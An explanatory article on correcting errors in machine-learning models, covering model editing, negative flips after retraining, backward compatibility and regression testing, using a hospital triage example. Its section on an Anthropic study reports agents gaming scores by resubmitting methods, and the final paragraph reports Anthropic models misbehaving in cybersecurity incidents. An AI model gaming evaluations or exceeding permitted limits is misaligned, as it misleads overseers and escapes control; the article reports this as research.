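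For a chatbot, the equivalent is to generate several answers to the same question. If bad advice appears by chance in one answer out of 10,000, two of three answers will contain it only about three times in 100 million. But if a question produces bad advice every time, all three answers will contain it.

### Model editing

Model editing changes a trained model's parameters directly. Developers mostly use it to correct facts in language models, such as the name of a company's director. In the "locate-then-edit" approach, researchers find a layer of the network that strongly affects the wrong answer, then alter it so that the same question produces a different answer. According to *EvoEdit* (2025), this approach began in 2022 with a method called ROME, which MEMIT later extended to many edits at once.

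A layer of this kind multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. If the vector $k$ represents the question, the layer's output is $Wk$. The simplest change that makes the output $v$ instead is

$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, but the edit also changes the output for any other question $k'$ by $(v-Wk)$ times $k^{\top}k'/k^{\top}k$. If $k$ is $(1,0)$, the output for a related question at $(0.6,0.8)$ changes by 60 per cent as much as the output for $k$, whether or not the related question's old answer was right. The output for a question at $(0,1)$ doesn't change. Practical methods add terms that protect other facts, but in a real network few questions are exactly at right angles to each other.

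Small side effects can add up over many edits. If each of 1,000 edits shifted an unrelated answer by 1 per cent of a full edit, the total shift would equal ten full edits if all the shifts were in the same direction, and about a third of one if their directions were random. *KLOD* (2026) describes this accumulation. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) links the loss of general ability under repeated editing to noise that moves the edited matrix away from its original state.

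*SCAN* (2026) sets out several tests that researchers normally use to judge an edit. Reliability is whether the model gives the new answer, generality is whether it also gives that answer when the question is reworded, and locality is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. A separate test of general ability uses broad benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

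A model can do well on the first three tests and still be badly damaged. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits one after another in five combinations of model and method. In three of them, the model's MMLU score fell to the level of guessing, even though every edit still counted as a success and the locality test showed no problem.

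Anand also found damage in models that kept their general ability. The test gave a model a passage that contradicted its learned answer about an unedited fact, and measured whether its output matched the passage or the learned answer. In the most confident quarter of these decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent after editing, while the overall error rate rose far less. A hospital that combined editing with a confidence threshold could therefore make the threshold less reliable without noticing.

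In medicine, *MedKIT* (2026) compared several ways of giving language models new knowledge. Editing parameters disturbed neighbouring facts and substantially reduced general abilities, while further training had milder effects on neighbouring facts. Methods that retrieve a relevant document and show it to the model did almost no damage, because they don't change the parameters. If a chatbot's error is a wrong fact, developers should try retrieval first.

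Other evaluations are more favourable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found no observable loss on six general benchmarks after editing models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) found minimal loss of knowledge and reasoning after edits that adapt a model to a user. These results suggest that editing doesn't always harm a model. But both papers measured average scores, which one new severe error would barely change.

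A hospital correcting one error would also make far fewer than 1,000 edits, so the worst of these results may not apply to it. Its edit might instead do too little. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) argues that the usual tests are artificial and simplified, and reports that editing has limited effectiveness in realistic use. Editing is a poor choice for the triage model anyway, because the model holds no single wrong fact about heart attacks to replace, and the developers would have to know which of its parameters respond to the noise.

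### Retraining and negative flips

If the training data caused the error, the developers can correct wrong labels or add records of similar heart attacks, preferably including some from the noisy machine, and then retrain the model. To help choose which labels to check, they can find the smallest set of label changes that would remove the error.

Retraining can change any of the model's answers. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. If an update raises the triage model's accuracy on 10,000 test patients from 98 to 98.5 per cent, the number of errors falls from 200 to 150, but some of those 150 may be negative flips.

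| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,730 | 70 |
| Old version wrong | 120 | 80 |

The update corrects 120 errors and creates 70, so the total falls from 200 to 150. Comparing accuracy before and after the update shows only the net reduction of 50, which would be the same if it had corrected 50 errors and created none, or corrected 200 and created 150.

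If one error in 100 is severe, there is about a 50 per cent chance that the 70 new errors include at least one severe error. The update could then correct the missed heart attack but introduce a missed stroke, and the nurse probably wouldn't consider the new version an improvement.

Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip in this way:

$$\text{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\text{new}}\neq y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\text{old}}=y_i\big]$$

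Here $\hat y_i$ is a version's answer and $y_i$ the right one. The rate in the example is 70 out of 10,000, or 0.7 per cent. (Some researchers divide by the 9,800 cases the old version got right, which gives slightly more.)

Flips occur even when only the random seed changes. Yan and colleagues trained the same small network twice on ImageNet and got error rates of 30.24 and 30.29 per cent, but 6.44 per cent of the test images were negative flips, which the first network classified correctly and the second did not. Doubling the number of training images per class lowered the error rate from 28.6 to 23.7 per cent but still produced negative flips on 4.0 per cent of the test images. Starting from the old version's parameters did not prevent flips either.

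Flips are also hard to predict. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. On multiple-choice questions, flips tended to occur where the old version had been unsure. On one set of programming problems, the old version's confidence predicted flips hardly better than chance. No other signal worked for every task and update.

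An update can also make a model less robust on some inputs without lowering its accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new version may still get a case right but fail when someone alters the input slightly, even though the old version handled the same alteration correctly.

### Reducing negative flips

Developers can train the new version to stay close to the old one where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues call their method focal distillation. It adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

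$$\sum_i\big[\alpha+\beta\,\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i^{\text{old}}=y_i)\big]\,D_i$$

$D_i$ is the distance between the two versions' outputs on training case $i$. (The paper prints a minus sign before the sum, which would reward distance instead of penalising it.) With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=5$, the penalty for departing from the old version is six times as large on cases the old version got right. In the experiment with the same network trained twice, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent and raised the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

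The trade-off was worse when the new version was trained on more data, which is closer to what the triage developers would do. Per 10,000 images, focal distillation avoided 113 negative flips but left the new version with 112 more errors overall. Keeping the new version close to the old one had also preserved about 240 old errors that ordinary retraining would have corrected. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which errors are worse, and the penalty treats them all alike. Developers could give more weight to cases where an error would be severe, but they would have to identify those cases in advance.

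Ensembles reduced the negative flip rate further, to 1.70 per cent when the old and new versions were both ensembles of 16 models. The rate kept falling as the ensembles grew, even after the error rate had levelled off. Averaging evens out random differences between training runs, so two large ensembles tend to make the same errors, even if they do not make many fewer than smaller ones. *ELODI* (2022) seeks the same benefit with a single model, because running 16 takes too much computation for most products. It also notes that some negative flips are high-confidence mistakes, which a confidence threshold would not stop.

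For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an add-on that makes a new version more compatible with the old one. It reduced negative flips by 40 per cent in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but by only 1 to 5 per cent where the new version was much better than the old.

Developers can also keep the old version and send it the riskiest cases. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10 per cent of cases. In one update, the old version repaired 29.4 per cent of the flips on a set of 164 programming problems, for a net gain of about three problems. In two other examples, it repaired flips but gave no clear net gain, because it also failed problems that the new version had solved. The researchers chose the signals for picking risky cases after seeing the results, so the gains in practice will probably be smaller.

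### Updates that break users' expectations

People who work with a model learn when to depend on it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that a system is reliable for elderly patients. A new version is right in 98 per cent of cases instead of 95, but now makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and keeps following its advice about them.

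They tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. Workers could accept an AI system's advice, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also work out the answer themselves, which neither earned nor cost them anything. The system was right 80 per cent of the time and failed on objects with certain visible features, so workers could learn when to ignore it. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85 per cent.

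Workers earned more after an update that introduced no new kinds of error, but when the update moved the errors to different objects, they earned less than workers whose system had never improved. Under the payment scheme, a worker who knew exactly when the first version failed would accept its advice on 80 per cent of objects and earn 3.2 cents per object on average. If all the new version's errors fell among those objects and she kept accepting its advice on them, she would be right on 65 per cent of all objects and wrong on 15 per cent, and her average earnings would drop to 0.2 cents. Workers did relearn when to accept the advice, but they lost money on the errors in the meantime.

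The triage nurse could be in the same position. She may have learned to ignore the model's ratings for walk-in patients with noisy recordings and to follow the rest. A new version that handles noise well but misses some strokes would be more accurate, but also more dangerous until she learned about its new errors.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the 10,000-patient example, that is 9,730 out of 9,800, or 99.3 per cent. But when they trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000, the second version was better overall but repeated only 40 per cent of the first one's correct answers. This is an extreme case, since few hospitals would use a model trained on 200 patients.

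To improve compatibility, they added an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version had got right, and found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of performance. Yan and colleagues tested essentially the same penalty on image models, with less success. It lowered the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 5.72 per cent on ImageNet but raised it from 7.77 to 11.07 per cent on a collection of wildlife photographs. Giving extra weight to the cases the old version got right seems to help less than training the new version on the old version's outputs.

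### Regression tests

In software, a regression is a fault that an update introduces or brings back. A regression test set is a fixed collection of cases that developers run on every new version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends filling it with typical tasks and earlier failures, and running it whenever the model, its instructions or the documents it draws on change. The triage developers should add the man's record, along with variations on it that they keep out of training, because the new version might otherwise pass by memorising his case.

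Passing such a test shows that the known errors are gone. A set that contains only the old version's failures cannot reveal any negative flips, because a flip is a case the old version got right. Developers also cannot use a clean result to work out an upper limit on the error rate, as they could with a random sample of patients, because they chose the cases by hand. A random sample of 1,000 of the 9,800 patients whom the old version rated correctly would contain about seven of the 70 flips. If only one of the 70 is severe, the sample has about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

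A fixed set also becomes outdated. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends testing each update on a fresh set of unfamiliar cases as well. It also proposes measuring how often two consecutive versions choose different outcomes:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr\big[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is version $t$'s choice for request $x$, such as answering, abstaining or calling a person. The measure ignores changes in an answer's content, so a chatbot that replaced good advice with bad would score zero. This is not a problem for triage levels, because the level is the whole answer.

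The hospital could compare versions this way without knowing the right answers. It could run both versions on 100,000 past records. If they disagreed about 2 per cent, staff would have 2,000 records to review, and could start with the patients who got a level 1 from one version and a level 5 from the other. This probably takes less work than any other way of finding a new severe error, though it will miss errors that both versions make.

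Chatbots need repeated tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual check of several Claude models, found that newer versions sometimes changed their output format, which can break a program that depends on it. One model wrote a database function that passed every test on one day and failed a security test on the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed something, but chance could also explain the difference.

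### Automated repair of ten failures

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a large test of whether AI systems can repair other models and limit the side effects (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The test covered ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and revealing private information. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, and checked the resulting model's score.

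Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{optimum}-\text{baseline}}$$

Going from 60 to 90 per cent on a benchmark with a maximum of 100 closes 75 per cent of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent.

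Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy results. Better evidence comes from a benchmark that the agents never saw, on which the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also helped in nearly all the simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Developers who tune a model until it gets one heart attack case right should likewise not expect the improvement to carry over to other cases.

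To limit side effects, the researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's score in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. They counted a drop as significant only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the new score lay entirely below the one for the old score. If a test had 500 questions and the original model got 60 per cent right, the score would have to fall by about 9 percentage points before they rejected the method. Anthropic's summary says the methods did not degrade capabilities, while the paper says more cautiously that they "largely" preserved them. Both say the methods may have harmed abilities that nobody measured. The researchers compared average scores and did not count negative flips, which are questions the original model got right and the changed model got wrong.

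Repairing one failure can make another worse, so when the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they made it work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model.

The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Human developers do much the same if they retrain a model with new random seeds until it gets the case of the man with the heart attack right.

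The study covered failures common enough that someone had built a benchmark for them. Chen and colleagues list rare and unknown failures as an open problem, because without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve. They suggest using methods that estimate very small probabilities instead. The approach has therefore not yet been shown to repair an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

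The table gives the remedy to try first for each kind of cause, and what can still go wrong.

| Cause | First remedy | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Correct them and retrain | Negative flips |
| Too few similar cases | Add such cases and retrain | Other rare combinations |
| A misleading clue, such as electrical noise | Remove the clue, or add cases in which it points the other way | The model finds another clue |
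| The random seed | Use an ensemble | Most members get the case wrong |
| Records that do not separate two illnesses | Add a measurement, or treat the whole group as urgent | More false alarms |
| A wrong fact in a language model | Show it a correct document | The document is missing or wrong |
| A random draw in a chatbot | Lower the temperature, or compare several answers | Questions that fail every time |
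| A fault in the software that runs the model | Correct the software | The fault appears only on some machines |

When nobody has found the cause of an error, the developers have to use remedies that work without knowing it. The hospital could immediately add the rule about heart attack warnings and have the nurse rate all patients with chest pain herself. If the model often fails on other complaints, the hospital should stop using it for patients with those complaints as well.

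After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and its pre-release checks had not revealed behaviour this severe. The company suspects that changes in training have since reduced the faulty reasoning behind the incidents. It also added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. These tests can catch the same behaviour in later models, but without knowing the cause, Anthropic cannot tell which other situations might trigger it.
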